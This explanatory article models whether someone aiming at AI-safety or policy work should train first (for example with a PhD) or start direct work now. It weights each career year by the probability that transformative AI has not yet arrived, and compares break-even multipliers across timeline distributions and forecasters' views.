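# Discounting career investment by the probability of early transformative AI

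## The choice between training and working now

Discounting career investment by the probability of early transformative AI is a way to estimate whether someone who wants to do good should train first or start useful work at once. Training takes years, and its benefits come later. If AI transforms the world before then, some or all of those benefits may be lost, so the estimate weights each later year of work by the probability that it comes before the transformation. The idea is found mostly in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of time or money. It matters most to people who plan to work on the risks of AI, because for them the arrival of very capable AI is almost a deadline.

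Suppose a graduate has an offer of an entry-level job in AI safety or AI policy, where people try to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. She also has a place on a five-year PhD programme that would make her better at the same work. She expects to work for 40 years. The non-profit 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to have an impact, is named after a career of roughly that length at 2,000 hours a year.

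One unit of impact is what she would achieve in a year of the entry-level job. The job is direct work, which produces impact now. The PhD builds career capital, meaning the skills, contacts, credentials and savings that raise a person's later impact. After the PhD, she would produce m units a year for the remaining 35 years. If m is 2, each of those years does as much good as two years in the entry-level job.

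### The choice without AI

We first ignore AI. If she starts now, she produces 40 × 1 = 40 units by retirement. If she does the PhD first, she produces nothing for five years and then 35 × m units. The two are equal when 35m = 40, so the break-even multiplier is 40/35, or about 1.14. This is low, since a PhD that made her 15% more effective for the rest of her career would be worth the wait.

The multiplier needed to justify training rises as the remaining career gets shorter. With 20 working years left, the same five years of training need a multiplier of 20/15, or 1.33, and with ten years left they need 2. The career capital topic page on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, gives the rule of thumb that the value of career capital is roughly proportional to the length of career remaining.

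Whether a PhD clears the 14% bar depends on the skill premium, which is the graduate's advantage over the same person without the training. 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful*, the current version of its advice on the subject, draws much of its evidence from how output changes with age. Incomes usually peak in the forties or fifties, on average at more than double their level at 25. Researchers and artists at their peak produce several times as many important works a year as they did at 25. These figures compare older people with younger ones, and the skill premium is bound to be smaller than the graduate's gain over her own starting level, because she would also get older and better at her work if she took the job instead.

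In a closer comparison from the same guide, people who finished college earn around 50% more than people who stopped at high school. Some of that gap probably reflects the certificate more than the learning. By one estimate, the final year of college raises earnings by about 30%, and each of the three years before it by only about 6%. The certificate can still be worth having if it leads to jobs in which the graduate can do more.

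The model measures impact, and earnings are only a stand-in for it. A PhD might raise her salary without making her any more useful to AI safety, or the reverse. The difference is clearer in the years after a transformation by AI. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the organisation, described an economic model by the research group Epoch AI in which human wages rise tenfold and then crash some years after AI can do every task. If 1% of tasks stay out of AI's reach, wages in Epoch's model keep rising. Which of these happens matters a good deal to someone planning an income, but Todd said that someone who wants to help the world mostly cares about whether the transition itself goes well.

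The example also understates what a PhD student produces and overstates what a new employee does. Lawsen (2023), in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines*, called the view that a PhD is pure delay "badly wrong". Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, thought a doctoral student was closer to a junior researcher than to a pupil, and cited a paper on AI that Collin Burns wrote in the second year of his PhD. People who go straight to work often spend their first couple of years learning the basics. If the graduate produced half a unit a year during her PhD, the break-even multiplier would fall from 1.14 to 1.07. Some career paths also require a doctorate, or nearly do, in which case she is choosing between two different careers.

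Training doesn't have to last five years. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Daniel Ziegler, who could already code and wanted to do technical AI safety research. He asked a leading researcher at OpenAI how to get in, studied deep reinforcement learning with a housemate for six weeks, and got a job on OpenAI's safety team. He may well be exceptional. The calculation assumes five years of zero output to keep the arithmetic easy to follow, and anyone with a real offer would do better to use their own numbers.

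### Arrival and its probability

*What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (Muehlhauser, 2019) defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, had used the term since 2016 to explain which AI work it wanted to fund. Much career advice refers instead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning a system that can match people at most intellectual work. AGI is defined by what a system can do, and transformative AI by its effect on the world. AGI could exist for some years before society changed on the scale of an industrial revolution, so a forecast for AGI may not hold for transformative AI. Below, "arrival" means the date when transformative AI, as defined by the model being discussed, first exists.

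Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, but the graduate can assign a probability to each possible date. These probabilities make up her timeline distribution. Suppose she thinks there is a 25% chance that it arrives within five years, a 25% chance that it arrives in the five years after that, and a 50% chance that it arrives later or never. The survival probability S(t) is the chance that it has not arrived by year t, so for her S(5) is 0.75 and S(10) is 0.50. The term "survival" comes from the statistics of lifetimes and does not refer here to whether humanity survives the arrival.

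The yearly hazard h is the probability that transformative AI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. If h is the same every year, the probability that it has not arrived after t years is S(t) = (1 − h)^t. A 50% chance of arrival within ten years requires (1 − h)^10 = 0.5, so h is about 6.7% a year. Dividing 50% by ten gives 5%, which is too low because each year's hazard applies only to the cases in which transformative AI has not already arrived.

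The graduate's own distribution also reaches 50% at ten years, but its hazard rises from about 5.6% a year in the first five years to about 7.8% in the next five. It rises because each period accounts for 25 percentage points of probability, but only 75 remain at the start of the second. With a constant hazard of 6.7% a year, S(5) would be 0.71 instead of 0.75. So two people who agree on when the probability reaches 50% can still disagree about how likely she is to finish a PhD in time.

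Suppose she knew that transformative AI would arrive at the end of year ten, and that nothing she did afterwards would make any difference. The job would then yield 10 units and the PhD 5m, so the break-even multiplier would rise from 1.14 to 2. With arrival at the end of year five, no multiplier would be large enough. Early arrival cuts both options short, but it hurts the PhD more because the PhD yields nothing until it is finished, while the job yields something every year.

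Both assumptions are too strong, because the arrival date of transformative AI is uncertain and work done afterward may still have some value. The model accounts for the uncertain date by weighting each year's work by the probability that transformative AI has not yet arrived.

### How the question became urgent

The term "career capital" comes from the book *So Good They Can't Ignore You*, and 80,000 Hours made it a central part of its advice. The organisation's list of the components of career capital includes character, meaning traits such as integrity and good judgement that lead others to trust a person. Its early advice leaned towards training. *Towards better EA career advice*, a critical post on the EA Forum, summed up the career guide's advice as being that a person's most impactful years are probably their forties, and that until then they should build broad, flexible skills because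 nobody can predict which opportunities will matter most.

In its December 2017 review, included in *Our mistakes*, 80,000 Hours reported that engaged readers were pursuing management consulting, software engineering and tech start-ups. It thought these were rarely the best first steps towards the problems it ranked highest, and that most people should enter a priority field directly or perhaps go to graduate school. One reason was that it believed discount rates on talent were high in some of its priority fields and had risen, which made career capital less valuable. These rates measure how much more an organisation wants a good recruit this year than the same recruit next year. A year later, 80,000 Hours wrote that it should have been more sceptical of what its survey of employers showed about discount rates.

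There is still a case for patience. Todd (2021) wrote in *Career capital* that most people have little impact in their first couple of jobs and that productivity in most fields seems to peak between 40 and 50. A 25-year-old graduate would therefore be most productive 15 to 25 years from now. But on the distribution above, there is an even chance that transformative AI will arrive at least five years before that period begins.

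80,000 Hours changed its strategy in 2025 to focus its proactive effort on helping people work on the transition to a world with AGI. It had ranked the risks of AI as its top problem since 2016, so the change was mainly one of urgency. It now thought AGI was plausible by 2030, though "far from guaranteed", which was much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It suggested that people working on other causes should also consider whether to aim for results sooner. 80,000 Hours described the strategy as a bet, and some readers thought it was a bad bet. One commenter worried about losing a general careers adviser, and argued that if transformative AI is five years away, the world needs people who have already spent their careers on nuclear risks or pandemics to do their best work now, whether or not they believe AI will arrive that soon.

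80,000 Hours' current advice warns against both starting direct work too early and training for too long. It describes Kate, who joined a non-profit straight from university, soon could advance no further, and then spent several years in the corporate world. She thinks she would have ended up ahead if she had started there. Its opposite example is someone who spends two years at the consultancy Deloitte before moving to a non-profit. Unless those years lead to a significantly more senior role, the person has lost two years of impact for nothing, and might have learned more at the non-profit.

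The guide advises that anyone who expects AI to change everything within five years needs a much better reason to delay working. A delay can still make sense. For example, one year of training that raises output by 30% for the next four years gives 5.2 units of output, against 5 for starting work at once. A footnote in the guide suggests splitting the future into scenarios, with AI arriving soon in some and later in others, and averaging over them. The model does the same with more scenarios and explicit probabilities.

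Todd's 2026 interview shows why the averaging alone does not settle the choice. He told 80,000 Hours listeners that some people argue for acting as if AGI will come soon, because the world would then be least prepared and help would do the most good. But he said a student who has just started college can do little about AGI in 2029, while someone who has spent ten years rising in government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. That could justify preparing for a later date, even at the risk of being too late. These multipliers are Todd's guesses. If they are anywhere near right for the graduate, she should still choose the PhD when the break-even multiplier is 2 or 3, but she should start work now if the training would make her only 20% more effective.

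### What the model needs

The example fixes the career at 40 years and the training at five. The answer then depends on five inputs.

1. The timeline distribution, which gives S(t) for every year of the graduate's career.
2. The speed of skill growth on each path. This decides how large m is, and whether her skill premium lasts for 35 years or fades as the person who took the job catches up.
3. The residual value r, the impact of a year's work after arrival as a fraction of what the same year would give before it. At r = 0 everything after arrival is worthless. At r = 1 arrival makes no difference to the choice, and the break-even multiplier goes back to 1.14.
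4. Leverage, or how much a given unit of work improves the outcome depending on when she does it. A year of AI policy work just before governments sign a treaty may be worth several ordinary years, and a year of building up a young field may be worth more the earlier it comes.
5. The chance that the plan does not hold: that she drops out, turns out to be badly suited to research, or learns something in year two that makes her want to leave for a job.

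## The basic calculation

Because the arrival date is uncertain, each year of the graduate's career is weighted by the probability that transformative AI has not arrived by then. Assuming for now that work after arrival is worth nothing favours starting work at once.

### Weighting each year

Let a(t) be the impact she would have in the year that begins t years from now. Her expected impact over a 40-year career is

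E = S(0) × a(0) + S(1) × a(1) + … + S(39) × a(39)

The first year begins at t = 0, when S is 1, and the fortieth begins at t = 39. Each year is weighted by S at its start, so it counts in full even if transformative AI arrives partway through it. A stricter rule would count only the years that end before arrival. With a constant hazard h, that rule multiplies every term by 1 − h, which lowers both plans' totals in the same proportion and leaves the choice between them unchanged.

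Suppose the hazard h is a constant 6.7% a year, which gives a 50% chance of arrival within ten years. The job yields one unit every year, so its expected impact is the sum of 40 survival probabilities: 1 + 0.933 + 0.871 + 0.812 + … This geometric series sums to (1 − (1 − h)^40)/h, or 14.0 units. Without AI, the same career would be worth 40. About 7.5 of the 14 units come from her first ten years, and less than one comes from her last ten.

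The PhD takes up her first five years, which have the highest weights. Those years account for 4.4 expected units, or 31% of the total, although they are an eighth of her career. The other 35 years account for 9.6 units, so the PhD plan yields 9.6m. The two plans are equal when 9.6m = 14.0, so the break-even multiplier is 1.45.

The same steps work for any timeline distribution and for k years of training:

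m* = (S(0) + S(1) + … + S(39)) / (S(k) + S(k+1) + … + S(39))

The top line is the number of useful years she can expect if she starts now, and the bottom line is the number she can expect after her training. With a constant hazard, the results are as follows.

| 50% chance of arrival within | Yearly hazard | Expected useful years, starting now | Expected useful years after a five-year PhD | Break-even multiplier, five years of training | Break-even multiplier, two years of training |
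|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 12.9% | 7.7 | 3.8 | 2.01 | 1.32 |
| 10 years | 6.7% | 14.0 | 9.6 | 1.45 | 1.16 |
| 20 years | 3.4% | 22.0 | 17.3 | 1.27 | 1.10 |
| No AI | 0% | 40.0 | 35.0 | 1.14 | 1.05 |

The PhD has to make her 27% more effective if the median is 20 years, 45% if it is ten, and about 100% if it is five. Shortening the median from 20 years to ten therefore matters much less than shortening it from ten to five. Shorter training requires a smaller gain. Two years of training need only a 32% gain even with a five-year median, and a single year needs about 8% with a ten-year median.

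These multipliers are lower than the ones for a known date. A known arrival at the end of year ten required a multiplier of 2, but a 50% chance of arrival within ten years requires only 1.45. This is because half of the probability lies beyond year ten, and in some of those futures she has decades to use the training. With a known arrival at the end of year five, no PhD could be worth it, but with a five-year median, a PhD that doubles her impact roughly breaks even. Lawsen's post *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines* warns against planning as if the median were the arrival date.

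The length of her remaining career also matters less once the calculation includes the chance of early transformative AI. Without AI, having 20 working years left instead of 40 raises the break-even multiplier from 1.14 to 1.33. With a five-year median, the multiplier rises only from 2.01 to 2.14. The extra 20 years are very unlikely to count, so a 45-year-old and a 25-year-old face nearly the same choice.

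The table assumes that she produces nothing while she trains, which counts against the PhD more when AI may come soon. The gain she needs equals the expected units she gives up during training, divided by the expected useful years afterwards. If she produces half a unit a year during the PhD, she gives up half as much, so the required gain halves, from 45% to 23% with a ten-year median and from 14% to 7% without AI. It is therefore especially useful for people with short timelines to know how much real research a particular programme would let them do in its first years.

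Even when the multiplier is above break-even, the job may be more likely than the PhD to turn out better. Take m = 2 and a ten-year median. The PhD yields 19.3 expected units against 14.0 for the job, over a third more. But it overtakes the job only if transformative AI arrives after year ten, which has a 50% chance of happening. There is also a 29% chance that AI arrives before she graduates and the PhD yields nothing. At the break-even multiplier of 1.45, she would come out ahead only if AI took more than 16 years to arrive, which has a probability of about one in three. The PhD can still match or beat the job on average because it yields much more when AI arrives late.

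Someone who cares only about the total good done should accept those odds, since many other people are making similar choices and their luck will partly even out. But a person who would find it unbearable to have contributed nothing may not accept them, and the formula doesn't account for that preference.

### Why a hazard acts like a discount rate

Economists long ago studied the same problem for people who don't know when they will die. Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, weighted the satisfaction a person would get from spending at each future age by the probability of being alive then. His formula had a second weight for impatience, meaning a preference for enjoying things sooner even when survival is certain. A later paper, *On Uncertain Lifetimes*, leaves out the second weight and discounts only by the probability of survival.

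The graduate's model leaves it out too. She values a unit of impact in 2045 as much as one in 2027 if it happens, and gives the later unit less weight only because it is less likely to happen.

The link to a discount rate is easiest to see with a single payoff. Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, describe a blackbird waiting by a raspberry bush for the fruit to ripen. A flock of crows may come first and eat everything. If the crows are equally likely to come at any moment, at a rate λ, then berries worth V calories that will ripen at time T are worth e^(−λT) × V to the blackbird today. The same formula gives the present value of a payment V due at time T when interest compounds continuously at rate λ.

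For the graduate, the crows stand for transformative AI and the berries for the work she could do after her PhD. A ten-year median corresponds to λ = 6.9% a year. This is slightly higher than the yearly hazard of 6.7% because λ is a rate at each moment, while the hazard is the chance over a whole year. After five years, the weight is S(5) = e^(−0.069 × 5) = 0.71. She discounts next year's work as she would discount money due in a year at 7.2% interest. That rate is steep for a 40-year project, which is why her last decade adds so little.

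An interest rate reflects what else a person could do with money in the meantime, but the hazard reflects only the chance that the later work comes too late. If the graduate learned that transformative AI could not arrive before she retired, she would stop discounting altogether, even if interest rates were 10%.

Labour economists worked out the break-even multiplier itself decades ago, with interest in the place of the hazard. Heckman, Lochner and Todd (2005), in *Earnings Functions, Rates of Return and Treatment Effects*, set out a model that the economist Jacob Mincer published in 1958. Everyone in it has the same ability. Some occupations require s years of schooling, during which people earn nothing, and everyone stops working at the same time T. Pay within an occupation is constant. Mincer asked how much more an occupation must pay for people to be willing to spend s years preparing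 for it. If the interest rate is i, the answer is

pay ratio = e^(i × s) × (1 − e^(−i × T)) / (1 − e^(−i × (T − s)))

If we replace i with λ, set s to 5 and T to 40, and read "pay" as "impact", this expression gives the graduate's break-even multiplier. With a ten-year median, the first factor is 1.414 and the rest of the expression is 1.028, so the multiplier is 1.45. The first factor makes up for the chance that AI arrives during the PhD, and the second for her retiring in the same year whichever plan she chooses. As Heckman and colleagues point out, the second factor approaches 1 as T gets large.

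Heckman and colleagues also used US census data from 1940 to 1990 to test the earnings equation that grew out of Mincer's work, and rejected some of its main predictions. They found that uncertainty about future earnings and the chance to decide on more schooling one stage at a time both change the estimated returns to schooling. These findings are a good reason to doubt that real wages follow the formula, but the graduate needs only the algebra, which holds whatever the labour market does. The point about stages still matters for her, because her plan also assumes that she decides once and sticks to it.

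### The shortcut that uses one probability

The survival probability at the end of training, S(k), can replace the 40-term sum. If S(k) is 0.5, the training keeps half of its value and has to double her impact to break even.

Lawsen did this calculation in 2023 for a six-year delay, using the community forecast for a question about AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting site. The forecast gave a 41% chance that AGI, as the question defined it, would come after January 2029, which was then six years away. It also gave a 9% chance that AGI had already been developed, in which case both plans were worthless, so only the other 91% mattered to the choice. Six years of delay would then leave a career with 41/91, or 45%, of its value, and the delay would be worth it if it raised impact by a factor of more than 91/41, or about 2.2.

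Lawsen didn't put much trust in the result, because he thought it very unlikely that work after AGI would be totally useless and didn't consider forecasts of this kind reliable enough to take at face value. He used the calculation to show that even if the median forecast for AGI is fairly soon, there is still a substantial chance that it arrives much later.

The shortcut works well for a project that has most of its effect at one time. Suppose an author thinks there is a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, and a book takes about five years to plan, sell to a publisher, write, print and get to readers. The book might come too late, so its expected value is 80% of what it would otherwise be. To match a project that would pay off immediately, it needs to be only 1.25 times as valuable. If the author's best idea is a book and the next best idea is half as good, AI timelines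 don't change the choice. Only S(5) matters here, as it did for the blackbird, because there is one payoff at one date.

A career pays off every year, and S(k) says nothing about how long the graduate can go on working after she finishes. Let L(0) be the number of useful years she can expect if she starts now. Let L(k) be the number she can expect from year k onwards if transformative AI has not arrived by then. The bottom line of the break-even formula is S(k) × L(k), so

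m* = (1 / S(k)) × (L(0) / L(k))

The shortcut keeps the first factor and drops the second. It is exact when L(k) equals L(0), meaning that a person who finishes training before AI arrives can then expect as many useful years ahead as she could at the start. This holds for every length of training only if the hazard is constant and she never retires. Otherwise, it holds only when the effects of a shorter remaining career and a changing hazard happen to cancel out.

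With a constant hazard, the shortcut's only error comes from ignoring retirement, which makes training look better than it is. For the five-year PhD, the shortcut gives 2.00, 1.41 and 1.19 for medians of five, ten and 20 years, while the full sum gives 2.01, 1.45 and 1.27. The error is larger when AI is further away because people are more likely to retire before it arrives. With no AI, the shortcut gives 1.00, meaning that any gain justifies the PhD, while the true figure is 1.14.

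A changing hazard can cause bigger errors. Lawsen's post gives other points from the same Metaculus forecast, which we can use to check his figure. The forecast put 25% on AGI before August 2024, 50% before July 2027, and 11% on AGI not coming before 2050. If we assume a constant hazard rate between consecutive dates and extend the last rate past 2050, someone starting a 40-year career in early 2023 could expect about 10.5 useful years. If AGI had still not arrived in January 2029, the same person could expect another 14. The full break-even multiplier for the six-year delay is therefore about 1.66, well below 2.2. If we instead draw straight lines between the dates and hold the curve flat after 2050, the multiplier is about 1.55.

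The shortcut was too pessimistic here because the forecast implied a hazard of about 12% a year up to 2029 and about 6% a year after that. A falling hazard makes sense when nobody knows how hard AGI is to build, since every year without it is some evidence that it is hard. Dasgupta and Maskin describe a similar result by Peter Sozou from 1998. In his model the hazard is constant but unknown to the decision-maker, whose estimate of it falls the longer a payoff goes without disappearing.

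The graduate's own distribution has S(5) = 0.75 and S(10) = 0.50, so the shortcut gives 1.33. If the hazard of 7.8% a year that she expects in years six to ten lasts until she retires, the full sum gives 1.49. If she thinks instead that transformative AI won't arrive during her career if it hasn't arrived by year ten, the full sum gives 1.25. Her forecast for the next ten years is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from her beliefs about later decades, which people rarely ask about when they discuss timelines.

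### Scenarios instead of years

Many people would find it easier to imagine a few possible futures than to assign a probability to every year. The graduate can list possible arrival dates, multiply the probability of each by what she would have achieved by then, and add up the results. This gives the same expected impact as adding up her impact in each year, weighted by the chance that the year counts.

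Ryan Kidd proposes a procedure of this kind in *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*. The reader writes down how likely AGI is to arrive in 2027, 2032 and 2042 and, for each date, the plan they would follow if they were certain of it. They estimate how much each plan would reduce the probability of a catastrophe and multiply that by the probability of the plan's date. They then work towards the plan with the highest score, which is the argmax.

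Kidd wrote the post because he had met many people who came to believe in short timelines and immediately dropped everything to work on projects that might pay off within a few years. He thought that many of them lacked the research experience to make much difference that soon. He said he spent a few hours thinking about the model and half an hour writing it up. Its dates are only defaults. One commenter, who expected AGI within five years, objected that they would mislead people like him, and Kidd replied that anyone could choose other years. A reader in late 2026 would have to choose other years anyway, because a plan for 2027 would have very little time to work.

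Read literally, the procedure scores each plan only in the future it was designed for. It should score each plan in every future under consideration, because a person has to choose a plan before she knows which future she is in. Suppose the graduate thinks there is a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives at the end of year five, a 30% chance that it arrives at the end of year ten, and a 20% chance that it arrives at the end of year 20. She can take the job, spend two years on a course that makes her 1.3 times as effective, or do a PhD that makes her twice as effective.

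| Plan | Units if AI arrives after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Expected units, all three futures | Weighted score in the plan's own future only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job now | 5 | 10 | 20 | 9.5 | 2.5 |
| Two-year course | 3.9 | 10.4 | 23.4 | 9.75 | 3.1 |
| Five-year PhD | 0 | 10 | 30 | 9.0 | 6.0 |

If she knew that AI would arrive after five years, the job would be her best plan. The course would be slightly better if it arrived after ten years, and the PhD would be clearly best if it arrived after 20. The short method scores each plan only in the future where it is best, which puts the PhD well ahead, with 6.0 against 3.1 for the course. But the PhD is the worst plan when scored across all three futures. The short method leaves out the ten or 20 units the job would produce if AI came later than expected, and the even chance that the PhD would produce nothing.

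The yearly sum gives the same totals. In this example, S is 1 for the first five years, 0.5 for the next five and 0.2 for the ten after that. The job yields 5 + 2.5 + 2 = 9.5 units, and the PhD yields 2 × (2.5 + 2) = 9 units.

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from the research group Forethought, also recommends multiplying each scenario's probability by a given strategy's "leverage", meaning the impact the strategy would have if that scenario came true. Because the strategy stays the same across scenarios, this approach fills in the whole row for each plan, as in the table.

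Kidd allowed for some of this in his caveats. He suggested that risk-averse people might blend parts of several plans, so that they would have some impact whichever date turned out to be right. The "~" in his title stands for this blending. One of his examples was short-term research projects that also prepare a person for longer-term ones. The course in the table is a compromise of this kind, and it has the highest average, so even someone with no aversion to risk would have reason to choose it.

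### How much the payoffs matter

The scenario form can also handle payoffs that no fixed multiplier would describe, but the answer then depends heavily on those payoffs. Suppose a first-year student thinks short and medium timelines are equally likely. She can sprint by studying machine learning full-time and trying to contribute to AI safety as soon as possible. Or she can invest by staying at university, building deeper foundations and perhaps helping the field to grow.

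With short timelines, the sprint is worth 5 units and the investment nothing. With medium timelines, the sprint is worth only 2, because she burns through her energy and savings without having learned enough, and the investment is worth 50. The sprint then has an expected value of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5, and the investment 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 50 = 25. If p is her probability of short timelines, the two are equal when

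5p + 2(1 − p) = 50(1 − p)

which gives p = 48/53, or about 91%. On these numbers she should stay at university unless she is more than 91% sure that timelines are short. Hardly anyone could justify that much confidence, so it looks as if she can ignore timelines altogether.

But the result depends almost entirely on the payoff of 50, which makes the investment 25 times as valuable as the sprint with medium timelines. If we cut the payoff to 20, the threshold falls to 78%. If we cut it to 10, the threshold falls to about 62%, and many people in AI safety are more confident than that in short timelines. A payoff of 10 is still five times what the sprint achieves with medium timelines, and much better than the doubling we assumed for the PhD. At even odds, the investment needs a payoff above 7 to beat the sprint.

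The sprinter's 2 units with medium timelines are just as questionable. In the graduate's model, someone who starts work now achieves more if AI comes later, because she has more years to work, but here the sprinter achieves less. That may be right for someone who would burn out or never get past junior work, but many people would keep learning on the job. If the sprinter also achieved 10 units with medium timelines, an investment worth 10 could never beat sprinting, because she would do equally well with medium timelines and better with short ones. If the investment were still worth 50, the threshold would fall only from 91% to 89%.

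Scoring each plan only in the scenario it suits can also give the wrong answer when there are two scenarios. Suppose the investment is worth 10 units with medium timelines, and the probability of short timelines is 65%. The sprint scores 0.65 × 5 = 3.25 with short timelines and the investment scores 0.35 × 10 = 3.5 with medium ones, so the student would invest. But the sprint is also worth 2 units with medium timelines, which adds 0.35 × 2 = 0.7 and brings its total to 3.95, so she should sprint.

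A commenter on Kidd's post raised a different problem with close results like these. Suppose someone would have eight times as much impact with long timelines as with short ones, but thinks short timelines are seven times as likely. The long plan comes out ahead by 8 to 7. She would then spend years working towards a future to which she gives one chance in eight, and the commenter thought the strain of acting against her own beliefs could outweigh the small advantage. A ratio of 25 to 3.5 would be a much better reason to accept that strain. When two plans are within 15% of each other, the payoffs are almost always too uncertain to tell which is better, and the plan she could keep up for years is the safer choice.

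## How the timeline distribution changes the result

Two graduates who both give transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving within ten years can still need very different gains to justify a PhD, depending on how they spread the probability before and after year ten.

### One median, five answers

Take a graduate who spreads the probability of arrival evenly over the next 20 years. If she counts work right up to the moment of arrival, her expected useful years equal the area under the survival curve S(t). Here the curve is a straight line from 1 down to 0, so the job yields the area of a triangle 20 years wide and one unit high, which is 10 units. When a five-year PhD ends, S is 0.75 and the line has 15 years left to run, so the PhD yields m × 0.75 × 15 / 2, or 5.6m. The break-even multiplier is 1.78. (Yearly sums, which count the year of arrival in full, give 1.75.)

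The table adds four other distributions with a median of ten years. In the log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, which produces a long tail of late dates. It gives an 80% chance that transformative AI arrives between 2.8 and 36 years from now. The last row represents the view of someone who thinks current methods will either produce transformative AI within ten years or fail to do so during the rest of her career.

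| Distribution (median ten years) | Chance of no arrival in five years | Useful years, starting now | Useful years after a five-year PhD | Break-even multiplier | Shortcut, 1/S(5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known date, end of year ten | 100% | 10.0 | 5.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Even spread over 20 years | 75% | 10.0 | 5.6 | 1.78 | 1.33 |
| Log-normal | 76% | 14.0 | 9.5 | 1.48 | 1.32 |
| Constant hazard | 71% | 13.5 | 9.3 | 1.45 | 1.41 |
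| Half within ten years, half after retirement | 75% | 22.5 | 18.1 | 1.24 | 1.33 |

Three of these people agree on the median and, within one percentage point, on the chance of finishing the PhD in time, but they need multipliers of 1.78, 1.48 and 1.24. The multipliers differ because the three people assign different probabilities to AI taking more than 20 years: zero for the even spread, 24% for the log-normal and 50% for the last row.

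The shortcut doesn't account for this, and its error is largest for the known date. The graduate is certain to finish, so the shortcut shows no loss, but she starts with ten useful years and graduates with five. A concentrated distribution works like a deadline, so each year of training reduces the time left by a year. With the even spread, her expected years fall from ten at the start to 7.5 at graduation, if AI hasn't arrived. With a constant hazard they fall only from 13.5 to 13.2, so the shortcut is nearly right. In the last row they rise from 22.5 to 24.2, so the shortcut undervalues the PhD, as it did with the Metaculus forecast that Lawsen used.

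### When more uncertainty favours training

Being less sure of the date means allowing for very early arrivals as well as late ones. An early arrival can wipe out the value of the PhD, but the two effects usually don't cancel out, because a late arrival often adds more to that value than an early one takes away.

Suppose the graduate was certain that transformative AI would arrive in year ten, and now thinks year two and year 18 are equally likely. The job still yields 10 units on average. The PhD used to yield 5m, and now yields nothing half the time and 13m the other half, for an average of 6.5m. The break-even multiplier therefore falls from 2 to 1.54. This happens because the early date removes only the five years of work the graduate expected after the PhD, while the late date adds eight. The multiplier falls only if the spread is wide enough. With equal chances of year five and year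 15, the PhD averages 5m again and the multiplier stays at 2.

Log-normal distributions with a ten-year median follow the same pattern. If 80% of the probability lies between 5.3 and 19 years, the multiplier is 1.77. It falls to 1.48 if the range is 2.8 to 36 years, and to 1.36 if the range is 1.5 to 68 years. Widening the range gives her more reason to start the PhD, even though it lowers her chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives from 92% to 76% and then to 68%.

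But a wider timeline distribution doesn't always favor training. Retirement limits how much a late arrival date can add to the value of training, so someone who already expected AI to come late has little to gain from more uncertainty. A graduate who was sure that AI would arrive after she retired needed a multiplier of 1.14. If she now thinks there is a 50% chance that it arrives in year ten, she needs 1.25. Uncertainty also weakens the case for the PhD when it only adds earlier dates. Someone certain that AI will arrive in year 20 needs 1.33, and moving a fifth of her probability to year five raises that to 1.42.

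If she moves the same fifth to year one, the figure is only 1.35. The PhD compares worst with the job if AI arrives the week she graduates, when the job would have produced five units and the PhD none. If AI arrives next year, neither plan achieves much, so that scenario has little influence on the choice. This holds only if a year of work is worth the same in every scenario, which people who urge others to plan for short timelines often deny.

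### The argument for broad timelines

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, argued in 2026 that nearly everyone's probability distribution for when transformative AI will arrive should be very wide. He thinks people should hold "broad timelines" and plan for the whole range, but instead they try to decide whether short or long timelines are right.

Ord's argument starts from the fact that experts still disagree despite growing evidence. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Both camps have moved their dates much earlier in recent years, so stubbornness doesn't explain the gap. Someone with a narrow distribution must think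 that informed people who disagree with her are very unlikely to be seeing things more clearly than she is. Ord thinks few people are entitled to that confidence, particularly because the experts come from different fields and no one is well placed to judge all their evidence.

Ord then points out that the experts' own distributions are wide. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is one of the best-known advocates of short timelines. In the early 2026 distribution that Ord discusses, the most likely year for AI to at least match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of this happening by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord also compares 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra for AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians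 were far apart, but all three curves had the same lopsided shape and overlapped a good deal. Someone who gives weight to each forecast should therefore have a wider distribution than any of the three.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that forecasters disagree partly because they use different definitions and so are forecasting different things. But they also found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Ord's premise therefore still holds, though pooling forecasts for different milestones would make the range look wider than it is.

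A more serious objection is that the experts may not deserve equal weight. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. This is a reason to trust the longest forecasts less, but it is weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, because a group can be right about the next 18 months and wrong about how much remains to be done after that. Sarma and colleagues note that no forecasts of AGI have resolved yet, so no group's accuracy on that question can be checked.

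Forecasters' changes of mind also support Ord. Eli Lifland, another author of *AI 2027*, had a median date for general AI of 2031 in April 2025 and 2035 by January 2026. By November 2026, after new evidence, he expected AI to take over AI research in 2027. A graduate can hardly be sure of her own estimate to within a year or two if a full-time forecaster's estimates can shift by several years within months.

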